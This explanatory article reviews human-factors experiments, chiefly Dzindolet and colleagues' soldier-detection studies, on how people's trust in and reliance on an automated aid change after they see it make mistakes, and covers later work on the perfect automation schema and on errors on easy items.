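# How trust changes when people see a soldier-detection aid make mistakes

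## What did participants have to do, and how were trust and reliance measured?

Researchers in human factors psychology, the study of how people work with machines, study trust in automation. They ask when people act on a machine's output, when they ignore it, and whether either response suits the machine's real ability. Around 2000, the psychologists Mary Dzindolet and Hall Beck, with Linda Pierce of the US Army Research Laboratory and several colleagues, ran a series of experiments on these questions. Students looked at photographs of open country and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. They had the help of an automated aid, a computer program that gives its own judgement on the task. In some of the experiments, students learned at the end that the aid had made fewer errors than they had, yet most still chose to rely on their own answers.

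### The Army's problem

Friendly fire caused 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Persian Gulf War, according to *Who Goes There*, a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. The office advised reading this figure with care because American losses were very low overall, so a modest number of accidents made up a large share of them. The war was also too short for troops to gain much experience. And American forces dominated the battlefield almost completely, so nearly every round fired was American, and a soldier who was hit had probably been hit by an American weapon. Even so, the office concluded that friendly fire might be a significant source of casualties.

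The armed forces wanted equipment to let a gunner check a target before firing. In 1996 they began a demonstration of rival systems, and DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, an article from the US military's news service, named the Army's battlefield combat identification system as one of the two most promising. According to Defense Update's *Battlefield Identification System (BCIS)* (2004), the gunner's vehicle sent an encrypted radio query to the target, and a friendly vehicle with matching equipment replied in less than a second, at ranges of up to 5,500 metres. The gunner then saw a flashing red dot in the sight and heard the word "Friend". If the target had no such equipment, the gunner got "Unknown". The Pentagon scrapped the system in 2001. Some other candidates needed no reply from the target. They compared its sound, heat or radio emissions with a library of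 stored signatures and classed it as a likely friend, foe or neutral.

This kind of equipment leaves the decision to fire with a person. "Unknown" could mean an enemy tank or an allied tank that lacks the equipment, so a gunner who takes it to mean "enemy" is relying on the system for information it can't provide. The opposite failure is to ignore the system or switch it off. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers described doing this with their automated systems.

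Building a more accurate machine would not necessarily solve the problem either. The case for giving soldiers such aids depends on person and machine together doing better than either alone. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods of a monitoring task that a human shared with an automated aid. The pair did not perform best at the setting where the aid performed best by itself. If that is right, an army can improve its equipment without improving how well soldiers use it, so it needs to know how soldiers decide whether to rely on the equipment.

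### The terms

Researchers have used "trust" in many senses, including a willingness to depend on someone and even the act of depending. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define it as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. A student trusts the program in this sense if she starts the slides feeling that it will help her spot soldiers she would otherwise miss.

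Reliance is behaviour. A student relies on the aid when he saw nothing but grass and answers "present" because the aid's judgement was "present".

Lee and See separate trust from reliance using a chain taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the aid shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance, whatever the level of trust. A measure of reliance is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of trust, and vice versa.

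A 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance can go wrong. *Disuse* is relying on an aid less than would give the best results, as when a student who is right on 70 percent of slides ignores an aid that is right on 90 percent. *Misuse* is relying on an aid more than would give the best results, as when a student who could be right on 80 percent of slides alone follows an aid that is right on 60 percent. Both definitions concern results over many slides, so following a good aid on one slide where it is wrong may still be part of a sensible policy.

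Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an aid and how good the aid is. A student who expects an aid to make about 20 errors in 200 slides is well calibrated if it then makes 20. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a machine's abilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them.

### One trial

Each participant used a computer to view about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. About half of the slides showed one soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees and sometimes hard to find, and the rest showed only terrain. Each slide stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second, long enough to take in the scene but not to search it.

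The aid was called the contrast detector. Dzindolet and colleagues report that the experimenters told participants it was a computer routine written to assist them, which rapidly scanned the photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. The aid displayed the word "present" with a red circle if it determined that a soldier was probably there, and "absent" with a green circle if not. The display showed no confidence level, so a judgement looked the same whether the case was clear or doubtful.

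Participants then answered the same question themselves, with no time limit. They were told to treat the two possible errors, reporting a soldier who was not there and missing one who was, as equally serious, although these errors would rarely be equally serious on a battlefield. Finally, they rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "highly confident" to "not at all confident". This rating was about their own answer, so it does not directly measure trust in the detector.

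The student had to say whether anyone was there, while a gunner has to say whose side a target is on. But the task kept the features that interested the researchers: a quick look, an uncertain impression and a machine's one-word judgement to compare with it. It also removed some of the obstacles that can keep people from relying on a machine they trust. The student had unlimited time to answer and could consult the detector without effort, so if she trusted it, little besides confidence in her own eyes would stop her from relying on it.

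The experimenters controlled the detector's accuracy. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), an experiment with 91 college students and 226 slides, some students worked without an aid. The researchers randomly assigned the others to a detector that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time, and these students learned its accuracy early on. In other experiments, the researchers set the detector's performance relative to the participant's own, so that some people had an aid that made fewer errors than they did and others had one that made about as many. The main strength of this design is that the researchers could change the aid while keeping the slides the same. With real equipment, the people who rely on a machine most may have the best machine or the least skill, and it is hard to tell which explains their reliance.

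The researchers could also change what participants believed about the source of the judgements. In one experiment, half of the participants expected help from the contrast detector, and the other half expected to see the previous participant's decisions. In the instructions, the researchers warned both groups that their aid was not perfect. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) used this comparison to study whether people treat a machine's judgement differently from a person's.

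### Before or after the answer

The experiments came in two versions, which differ only in when the participant saw the detector's judgement.

In the aid-first procedure, participants saw the detector's judgement before they answered, as a gunner would, so it could influence their answers. Agreement with the detector is weak evidence of reliance, because a student who answers "present" after a red circle may have seen the soldier without help. The researchers therefore compared how often participants made errors on slides where the detector was wrong with how often they did so on slides where it was right.

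In the aid-after procedure, participants looked at each slide, answered, and rated their confidence before seeing the detector's judgement. The judgement could not affect their answer on that slide, so their scores over the 200 slides measured how well they did without the detector's help. They could also observe the detector's performance, including any mistakes they were able to recognise. At the end, the experimenters told some participants how many errors they and the detector had made. Because reliance on the detector could not be measured from the participants' answers, the researchers needed another way to measure it.

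### The payment choice

After the last slide, participants learned that they could earn coupons for the student union cafeteria, worth 50 cents for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. They had to choose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count, and then explained their choice in writing.

Suppose a participant had erred on a fraction *e* of the slides and the detector on half as many. Ten trials at 50 cents each are worth at most $5, so the participant's own answers would earn 5(1 − *e*) dollars on average and the detector's would earn 5(1 − *e*/2), which is 2.5*e* dollars more. For a student with 40 errors in 200 slides, against 20 for the detector, the expected payments are $4.00 and $4.50. If the two sets of errors were independent, the student's own answers would still pay more in about one draw in six, the detector's would pay more in about five out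 of eight, and the rest would be ties. Participants could not know the draw in advance, so the detector was the better choice for any of them who had made twice as many errors as it did.

When the detector has made half as many errors as the participant, choosing to be judged on one's own answers is a clear sign of disuse. The participant makes only one decision, and the detector is the better choice for earning coupons. Anyone who has heard both error totals can work this out, and choosing the detector takes no more time or effort than refusing it. In a 1999 experiment by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck, participants knew from feedback that their aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, so a student who still preferred their own answers did so knowing the aid's record. When the two totals are about equal, neither option is better for earning coupons and neither counts as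 disuse. When the aid makes more errors than the participant, choosing it would be misuse.

The choice alone does not show why a student made it. She may refuse the detector because she distrusts it or because she would rather earn coupons for her own work. Dzindolet and colleagues collected written justifications to help separate such reasons. The stakes were also small and did not vary, although the researchers acknowledged that consequences might matter and called for tests in more combat-like conditions.

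### Measuring trust

The researchers measured trust through participants' own reports. In one measure, participants estimated before the slides began how many errors their aid would make in the coming 200 trials. In Lee and See's terms, this estimate is a belief about the aid, which underlies trust but is not the same as trust. Other researchers have proposed models in which trust is the predicted reliability of the system, and under those models the estimate would measure trust directly. The estimate can be compared with the number of errors the aid actually made, such as a forecast of 20 errors with a record of 40. A rating of how trustworthy the detector seems is not on the same scale as the aid's errors, so it can show that trust rose or fell, or that one group trusted the aid more than another did, but not by itself whether a given level of trust was too high.

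Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested trust and reliance together in the three studies of *The role of trust in automation reliance*, and ended by calling for valid and reliable self-report measures of trust in automation. This is a fairly large admission, because trust is the central idea of their work, and it makes the behavioural measures stronger evidence than the self-reports.

### The participants

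Most of the participants were students at Cameron University in Lawton, Oklahoma, where Dzindolet taught. Nearly 275 students took part in the three experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2002, and the three studies of 2003 also drew on Cameron students. The slides showed terrain from Fort Sill, where Pierce worked at the Army Research Laboratory's site. The setting was military and the research question was the Army's, but the participants were undergraduates who could lose at most a few dollars' worth of lunch.

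## What happened after participants saw the aid make mistakes?

### Expectations before the first slide

Participants began with a high opinion of the machine. In the 2002 comparison of machine and human aids, students predicted how many errors their aid would make on the next 200 slides. On average, they predicted 14.19 errors for the machine aid, a contrast detector, and 46.17 for the human aid, a previous participant, according to Dzindolet and colleagues' 2001 report for the Army.

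By those figures, the students expected the detector to be correct about 93 percent of the time and a fellow student about 77 percent. Guessing every time would produce around 100 errors, so they expected a fellow student to do a good deal better than chance. They expected the detector to make fewer than a third as many errors as the fellow student.

The students seem to have taken some notice of the warning that their aid was not perfect. Fourteen errors in 200 is about one in every 14 slides, which is very good but still fallible. They had little else to go on, since they had not yet watched the detector work. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that people who have never worked with an aid fall back on a stereotype of machines, and they call the result a bias toward automation. They also cite contrary evidence from a 1973 paper by Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry that people tend to start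 with low expectations of automation.

It is fair to call the gap between the two forecasts "bias", since the students knew equally little about either aid. It is less clear that the forecast of 14 errors was too optimistic in itself, because the experimenters decided how accurate the detector would be. The forecast was a modest miss if the detector went on to make 20 errors, but badly wrong if it made 80.

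A student who believed both forecasts and considered herself a typical participant would have expected to earn about $4.65 in coupons from the detector's answers and $3.85 from her own. Before the slides, she should therefore have found it easy to choose payment based on the detector's answers.

### The choice after the slides

Most students who had worked through the slides chose their own answers. In the 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67 percent did so after feedback that the detector had made half as many errors as they had. Dzindolet and colleagues report that 81 percent did so in a group who also knew from feedback that the detector had done far better than they had. That figure comes from a manuscript that Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and Dawe submitted to the journal *Human Factors* in 1999, apparently an early version of their 2002 article.

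Only a third of the students in one group and a fifth in the other chose the detector, compared with the half expected if they had chosen at random. The difference between the two groups deserves little weight. The 2002 article reports three experiments with nearly 275 students in total, and each experiment had several conditions, so the number of people behind any one percentage was probably small. In a group of 25, a share of 81 percent would have a margin of error of about 15 points, which is enough to cover the gap. Moes and colleagues presented their result as a conference poster, which usually gets less scrutiny than a journal article.

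The direction of the result is better supported, because it recurred. Disuse prevailed in both payment experiments in the 1999 manuscript and in the experiment by Moes and colleagues, whether the reward was cafeteria coupons or extra course credit. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite Riley (1996), who found that students preferred manual operation to automated control even when working manually was clearly not the best strategy. So the preference does not seem to be limited to tasks with camouflage slides.

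The forecasts and the payment choices came from different experiments, so the forecasts may not explain the choices. In the forecasting experiment, the instructions said that participants would see the aid's judgement before each answer, whereas the payment experiments used the aid-after procedure. Similar students took part in both, but the figures are not evidence that any one person forecast 14 errors and then turned the detector down.

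### What a student could learn from 200 slides

In the aid-after procedure, students who received no feedback saw their own answer and the detector's for each slide, but not the correct answer. They could be certain only of how often the two answers differed.

In the earlier example, the student made 40 errors in 200 slides and the detector made 20. If we again assume that their errors are independent, the slides divide as follows.

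| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Student right** | 144 | 16 |
| **Student wrong** | 36 | 4 |

The student and the detector disagree on 52 slides, and the detector is right on 36 of them, or 69 percent. In general, if the student errs on a fraction *e* of the slides and the detector errs on half as many, the detector is right in (2 − *e*)/(3 − 2*e*) of their disagreements, which is always at least two thirds. Someone who knew these error rates and had no other information about a slide would therefore side with the detector whenever the two disagreed.

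The student has no such access. If she assumes her own answers were all correct, she will count all 52 disagreements as the detector's mistakes, which is more than two and a half times the true number and almost four times the average forecast. If she still believes the forecast of 14 errors, the same 52 disagreements imply that she was wrong about 44 times. Both readings fit what she saw, because the disagreements alone don't show whether she or the detector was wrong each time.

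On slides where the soldier stood in plain view, she could be confident that an "absent" from the detector was a mistake. But when she missed a well-hidden soldier and the detector found him, she saw only a photograph of grass and the detector's report that someone was there. She would therefore know about some of the detector's mistakes but almost none of her own.

For this reason, a student without feedback who chose her own answers was not necessarily unreasonable. Her choice still counts as disuse, because the detector would have earned her more. But the clearest cases of disuse come from students who had heard the totals, and both the 67 percent and the 81 percent figures are for such students.

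An aid can disappoint people and still make fewer errors than they do. On average, participants forecast that the detector would make about 14 errors. If it makes half as many errors as a student, it will exceed that forecast whenever she makes more than 28. If she makes 40 errors and the detector makes 20, it has made about six more than she expected but 20 fewer than she did. Whether she should rely on it depends only on how its errors compare with hers.

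### What feedback changed

Feedback on performance shows people how far their disagreements with the aid come from their own errors rather than the aid's, so it should reduce disuse. Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce (2000) used the same slides and procedure and told students about the detector's superior performance after each trial, at the end of the 200 trials, or at both points. According to Dzindolet and colleagues' summary, this feedback made disuse less common.

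The researchers had expected feedback to work partly by changing students' view of themselves. People tend to overestimate their own abilities, and feedback could correct this, for example by showing a student who thought she had made 15 errors that she had made 40. To make the payment choice, a student compares her estimate of her own errors with her estimate of the detector's. The researchers call the result of this comparison the aid's perceived utility.

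Research on alarms gives some independent support for telling people about a machine's record. People begin to ignore an alarm that has sounded falsely before, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) reduced this effect by telling people how trustworthy the alarm was.

But the improvement in the soldier-detection task was limited. Dzindolet and colleagues describe disuse in the payment experiments as widespread and difficult to improve, and a large majority of the students who heard that the detector was far superior still refused it. Unless they disbelieved the totals, these students knowingly turned down the option likely to pay more. Ignorance of the detector's record can therefore explain only some of the disuse.

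### Human and automated aids

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) found that students showed more disuse of automated aids than of human ones, even though their self-reports favoured automated aids. The students had expected the human aid to make over three times as many errors as the automated one, so if they had acted on their forecasts, they would have rejected the human aid more often.

This result separates two tendencies that the payment choice alone does not distinguish. Students preferred their own answers whether the alternative came from a machine or a person, which the researchers describe as a bias towards relying on oneself. Students also penalised the machine more than the person. Only this additional penalty needs an explanation based on how people think about automation. The researchers proposed the perfect automation schema, in which people believe that a machine either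 works perfectly or is broken.

When students explained their choices in writing, those with a human aid were more likely to cite fairness or a duty to rely on themselves. These reasons should have led more of them to refuse the aid, so the additional penalty for the machine might have been larger if the two groups had not differed in this way.

One weakness of the comparison is that participants thought of the "human aid" as the previous student in the experiment, who had the same task and no special skill. They might have reacted differently to errors by a trained observer, from whom they would have expected more. If people lose more trust when their expectations were high, a human expert's errors could reduce trust as much as a machine's. The experiment cannot show whether participants were reacting to the aid being a machine or to their own high expectations, because they expected more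 of the machine than of the person.

### Trust before and after experience

The forecasts and payment choices do not directly show what happened to trust. *The role of trust in automation reliance*, a 2003 article, examined this. Its first two studies compared trust before and after experience with the aid. They also varied the feedback students received and whether students could see the aid's decisions.

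Dzindolet and colleagues report that the students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but distrusted even reliable aids after seeing them make errors. Experience with an aid is supposed to bring people's trust closer to its real ability. Losing trust in a poor aid does this, but for students with reliable aids, experience apparently moved trust further from the aid's ability.

Trust could fall between the first slide and the last because of the aid's errors, but also because students get tired, get used to the task or form a view of their own skill over 200 slides. A later study in the same article gave better evidence that the errors were responsible. It found that students kept more trust in an erring aid when they had an explanation of why it might err, and an explanation would not obviously make them less tired.

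Some conditions varied the feedback students received and whether they could see the aid's decisions. Students relied on the aid appropriately only when they both received continuous feedback about performance and could not see the aid's decisions, including its mistakes.

It makes sense that hiding the aid's mistakes was not enough by itself. A student who sees neither the aid's decisions nor continuous feedback on performance can only compare her stereotype of machines with her opinion of her own eyesight. She may think the detector is good but that she is better. It is more surprising that continuous feedback failed when the mistakes were visible, because it gave students the information they needed to see that the aid was better. If a student had cared only about the two error rates, watching the individual errors should have made no difference, since the score already included them.

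This is the best evidence in these early experiments that seeing mistakes has an effect beyond that of knowing how many there were. Similarly, someone who watched an operation go wrong may find it hard to give the surgeon's complication rate its proper weight, even though the rate already includes that operation.

The result does not completely isolate the effect of mistakes, though. Hiding an aid's decisions also hides its successes and all of its disagreements with the student, including the many in which it was right and she was wrong. Judging by the table above, a student could mistake a correct but surprising judgement for an error. So the damage may have come from visible disagreement in general, and only partly from true mistakes. To separate the two effects, experimenters would have to hide only the aid's errors, or only the disagreements in which it was right.

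The successful condition, which hid the aid's conclusions, also cannot be copied directly in real equipment, because a gunner who cannot see what the identification system concludes gets no help from it. The conclusions can be hidden only when someone decides in advance whether to give the machine a whole task, as students did when they chose whose answers would earn the coupons.

### Did "a few mistakes" cause the disuse?

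The aids in these experiments made more than a few mistakes, although summaries of this research often state that people abandon an automated aid after only a few. If students actually made about 46 errors, the number forecast for a fellow student, then even a good detector, which made half as many, made about 23. It had therefore failed on roughly one slide in nine by the time of the payment choice.

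How many of the aid's errors students noticed depended on the procedure. Students who got feedback after each trial could learn of every error. Those who saw only totals at the end could learn how many errors there were, but not which slides they were on. Those who got no feedback could identify errors only on slides where they were sure of the answer, and they might also have mistaken some of the aid's correct answers for errors. "A few" could fairly describe the errors that students recognised with certainty, but not the errors that the aid made. The payment choice cannot show how many errors they noticed.

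The researchers also did not vary the number of visible mistakes by itself. When they gave some students a superior aid and others an inferior one, they changed both the number of errors and whether the aid was worth using. The same limitation applies to the experiment with detectors that were right 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time, which would make about 23, 57 and 90 errors over 226 slides. Dzindolet and colleagues note that students relied no more on the more accurate detectors than on the less accurate ones. The researchers used the aid-first procedure in that experiment and told students the detector's accuracy early on, so it is not a direct test of what happens after the slides. Still, it gives no sign that reliance falls steadily as mistakes accumulate. Hiding the aid's decisions comes closer to changing only the visible mistakes, but it compares seeing all the mistakes with seeing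 none.

The word "after" in the usual summary also implies that trust falls early, at the second or third error. Students made the payment choice only once, at the end, so it cannot show when a student turned against the detector. She may have done so at the first obvious error or in the last 50 slides, or she may have intended from the start to be paid for her own work. Research on reliability and reliance more broadly had the same gap. It had concentrated on the automation's error rate, according to Sanchez in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, and had almost completely ignored how errors are distributed in time.

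In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray studied behaviour over a longer period, and their results do not suggest that people suddenly abandon automation after a failure. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. The plant had three subsystems, each of which participants could easily switch between manual and automatic control. One subsystem failed periodically under either kind of control. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, some participants favoured manual control and others favoured automation, and they rarely changed their allocation within a session, even after a failure. The psychologist Bonnie Muir had predicted that trust would fall quickly after such failures and recover slowly. Participants' use of the automation was related to how they rated its ability relative to their own.

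Differences between the plant and slide tasks could explain the contrast. The plant's operators were running a continuous process, and the failure also occurred under manual control, so they couldn't avoid it by switching to manual. Students viewing the slides could rely on their own answers instead. Even so, the operators did not give up the automation despite repeated failures, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that a few mistakes are enough to make people abandon it.

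A flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) is even harder to reconcile with such a rule. Participants did two tasks by hand while an automated system handled a third, a monitoring task. For some participants the system was right 87.5 percent of the time throughout, and for others only 56.25 percent. Both groups relied on it too much. People who had only the monitoring task did not, so workload was probably a large part of the reason. A busy operator has less opportunity to notice errors and less capacity to take over.

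Other participants had a system whose reliability switched between the two levels every ten minutes, and they relied on it appropriately. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) suggested that the changes made these participants more sceptical and therefore more watchful. Their system failed more often overall than the better steady system and less often than the worse one, so the number of failures cannot explain why only they monitored their system properly.

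## Why do visible mistakes lower trust so much?

A single error is weak evidence against an aid that is usually right. Suppose a student expects the detector to be right on 93 percent of slides, which was roughly the average forecast, and is as sure of this as if she had seen 93 successes in 100 trials. One more failure lowers her estimate to 93 in 101, or about 92 percent. If she is only as sure as ten trials would make her, the same failure lowers it to about 85 percent. But a less certain estimate also moves faster toward the detector's actual record as evidence builds up. After 200 slides with 20 errors, the more certain student should expect the detector to be right 91 percent of the time, and the less certain student 90 percent.

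Ordinary updating, in which every success and every failure counts as one more observation, cannot easily explain the distrust of reliable aids that Dzindolet and colleagues reported. Researchers have suggested instead that people think of machines as either perfect or broken, mostly notice the errors that make a machine look incompetent, or are affected more by failures than by successes.

### Perfect or broken

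Dzindolet and colleagues favoured an explanation called the perfect automation schema, the belief that machines are either perfect or broken. Someone who believes this takes a single error as proof that the machine is broken.

A student might think there is an 86 percent chance that the detector works perfectly and a 14 percent chance that it is broken and right only half the time. She would expect it to be right on 93 percent of slides, just like the student who imagines 93 successes in 100. After one error, she would have to rule out that it works perfectly, and her expectation would fall to 50 percent. So although the average forecast of 14 errors is not a forecast of perfection, it is equally compatible with the schema and with ordinary updating. Only the reaction to an error can distinguish the two.

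The early evidence for the schema was indirect. Dzindolet and colleagues inferred it from the finding that students were more willing to reject a machine than a fellow student. Later summaries can make the evidence sound more direct than it was. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, an article that introduces a scale for complacency about machines, the originators of the idea observed that people with a stronger schema lost more trust after errors. But nobody could measure how strongly a person held the schema until Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*.

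The questionnaire has one scale for high expectations of machines and another for all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine works perfectly or not at all. In two studies, people filled it in, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. All-or-none thinking predicted how much trust they lost after errors, but high expectations did not, and the two scores were only weakly related. The schema was supposed to explain both why people expect so much of machines and why they react so badly to errors. These results support the second explanation but weaken the first. Huber and colleagues suggested that all-or-none thinking alone may best represent the schema.

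Gibson, Capiola and colleagues noted that answers to questionnaire items meant to measure the same thing did not agree well, and they wrote a more consistent version. The new version predicted people's views of a system's trustworthiness, their intention to rely on it and their willingness to endorse its use about as well as the old one did, so they found no stronger link by measuring more consistently.

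Gibson and colleagues also describe the schema as high initial expectations combined with low forgiveness after a failure. That description cannot explain why people are unforgiving, because it already includes being unforgiving. The belief that machines are either perfect or broken avoids this circularity, since a person can hold it before seeing any failure.

High expectations may even increase trust in an aid. People with higher expectations of automation trusted the machine more in two simulations of work with robots, and among F-16 pilots asked about a system that automatically keeps their aircraft from hitting the ground. All-or-none thinking was unrelated to their trust. These results may be compatible with Huber and colleagues' finding, which concerns how much trust people lost after errors rather than how much they trusted the machine.

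If trust falls because people's expectations were disappointed, raising those expectations should make it fall further. Two reports describe experiments that changed what people expected before they used an aid. In *Don't Let Me Down*, Mayer, Fisk and colleagues (2006) gave participants low, neutral or high expectations of a collision-warning system, which then either raised false alarms or missed real dangers. People with high expectations relied on the system more at first and continued to rely on it too much. Only the neutral group began to adapt to the type of error the system made.

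*Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) reports experiments in which small differences in how an aid was described changed people's expectations. The effects on younger and older adults' use of the aid lasted through some failures, then faded with experience. High expectations therefore seem to have sustained use of the aid for a while. However, this evidence concerns use rather than trust, and an expectation taken from a short description may be weaker than a long-held belief about machines.

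The comparison that inspired the schema used only a fellow student as the human aid. In the most direct challenge to the schema, *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) described the human adviser as an expert. Across three experiments, 823 participants took advice from this expert, an artificial intelligence or a conventional decision support system. They assessed loan applications, estimated the number of malignant cells in simulated X-ray scans, or judged the contents of containers at a simulated chemical plant. Half of the participants in each experiment received one obviously wrong recommendation, and the rest received only correct ones.

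Participants trusted the human most in all three experiments. In the X-ray experiment, average trust on a 100-point scale was about 83 for the human, 66 for the artificial intelligence and 70 for the decision support system. An obvious failure generally reduced trust, although the fall from about 81 to 78 in the loan experiment could have been due to chance. Failures did not reduce trust in the machines more than trust in the human. The researchers suggested that people now have an "imperfect automation schema", meaning that they expect machines to make mistakes.

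These participants saw a description of an expert and may not have believed that the advice came from a person. The researchers also measured trust only at the end, so they could not show that people expected less of the machines from the start. But the result suggests that students in the original comparison may have judged the fellow student leniently because they expected little of a beginner.

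Researchers still use the schema to explain why people underestimate imperfect aids, as in the 2025 article *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. But in the loan experiment, participants whose adviser made no errors rated it only about 86 percent reliable. Disappointment at errors cannot explain why these participants underestimated their adviser, because they had not seen any.

### Errors on easy items

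Another explanation is that some of the aid's errors are obvious, meaning that the aid is wrong about an item that the person finds easy and is sure about. The student in the soldier-detection task could spot such errors without feedback, and these errors may have made the detector look worse than it was.

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in two studies in which participants used an automated aid to look for targets. In the first, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. In the second, it made mistakes either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult trials, and the researchers also varied whether the mistakes were misses or false alarms.

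In both studies, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target on weak evidence and performed worse overall. The aid's misses and false alarms had similar effects. The loss of trust matters because people needed the aid on the difficult trials, though not on the easy ones.

An invented example shows how damaging this can be. Suppose 100 slides are easy and 100 are hard. A student is right on 98 percent of the easy slides and 60 percent of the hard ones, so she makes 42 errors. The detector is right on 90 percent of each kind, so it makes 20 errors. If the two make their errors independently within each kind of slide, the averages are as follows.

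| | Easy slides | Hard slides |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of slides** | 100 | 100 |
| **Student's errors** | 2 | 40 |
| **Detector's errors** | 10 | 10 |
| **Disagreements** | 11.6 | 42 |
| **Disagreements in which the detector is right** | 1.8 | 36 |

On the easy slides, the student makes only two mistakes and notices nearly all ten of the detector's. On the hard slides, her answer differs from the detector's 42 times, and she cannot tell which is right. The detector is right in 36 of these cases, but she has little reason to suspect this because she has just watched it miss soldiers in plain view.

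Even a fairly modest student would get the comparison wrong. Suppose she blames the detector for every disagreement on the easy slides and splits the blame equally on the hard ones. She will count about 33 errors for the detector and 21 for herself. To make the totals equal, she would have to blame herself for nearly two thirds of the disagreements on hard slides, even though she has seen no evidence that she was wrong on any of them.

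The number of errors she notices also depends on how many are on easy slides. If the detector made two errors on easy slides and 18 on hard ones, its total would still be 20, but she would notice about two instead of ten. Two equally accurate detectors could therefore make very different impressions on her.

With the original detector, she would do best to keep her own answers on the easy slides and use the detector's on the hard ones. She would then make 12 errors, fewer than she or the detector would make alone. If the detector's errors on easy slides make her stop using it completely, she loses its help on the hard slides and makes 30 more errors.

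Biased noticing can hardly explain why most students who had heard the two totals still refused the detector, because hearing them would correct a student's mistaken impression.

Easy errors could also lower trust because people may reason that an aid that fails on an easy item will surely fail on a hard one. This is usually a good inference about a person, since someone who overlooks a soldier standing in the open will probably overlook a hidden one too. It is less reliable for a program that searches photographs for contrasts, because the slides that are hard for the program may not be the ones that are hard for people.

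Researchers can separate the effect of noticing errors from the effect of what people infer from them by making every error equally easy to see. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that came close to this, with 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants could check each result against a sketch of the intended diagram, and afterwards they saw a summary of the tool's performance. They then bid money for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents each time it succeeded.

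The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People bid 23 cents on average after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected a clear effect, partly because in two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, people thought a system was less accurate if it had made mistakes on easy tasks. However, the change in participants' general opinion of how useful AI is to them was slightly less favourable after failures on easy diagrams.

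This suggests that easy errors reduce reliance mainly because people notice them. If people had drawn much harsher conclusions from easy errors than from hard ones, their bids should have differed even when both kinds were clearly visible. The study was designed to detect a difference of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. Drawing diagrams is also very different from searching for soldiers, and nobody has repeated the comparison with the soldier slides.

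People can also lose trust in an aid when they only suspect that it is wrong. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to judge how well six applicants suited a job. Participants saw a CV and an algorithm's suitability score for each applicant. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40 percent too low, but nobody told participants which. After each applicant, participants rated on five-point scales whether the score was what they had expected and how much they trusted the algorithm.

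Trust was 0.44 points higher when the algorithm's scores were accurate than when they were inaccurate. Accurate scores violated expectations by 0.62 points less, and each extra point of violation was associated with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplying these gives about 0.45 points, so violated expectations statistically account for the whole effect of accuracy on trust. They account for only part of accuracy's effect on how closely people followed the algorithm's scores.

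The analysis does not prove that violated expectations caused the loss of trust, because participants rated both at the same time. The researchers also chose this explanation after preregistering a different one. Still, participants lost trust without proof of an error. A score probably surprised them when it conflicted with their own reading of the CV. If so, a correct but surprising score would presumably have lowered their trust too, as some of the detector's correct judgements may have done.

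### Failures and successes

People might also lose more trust from a failure than they gain from a success, whether the item was easy or hard. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured this by having 75 participants rate their trust in an aid after each of 40 memory trials. Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then did another memory task. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust on a sliding scale, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

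The average changes in trust depended on who had been right. Two other combinations were too rare to analyse.

| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

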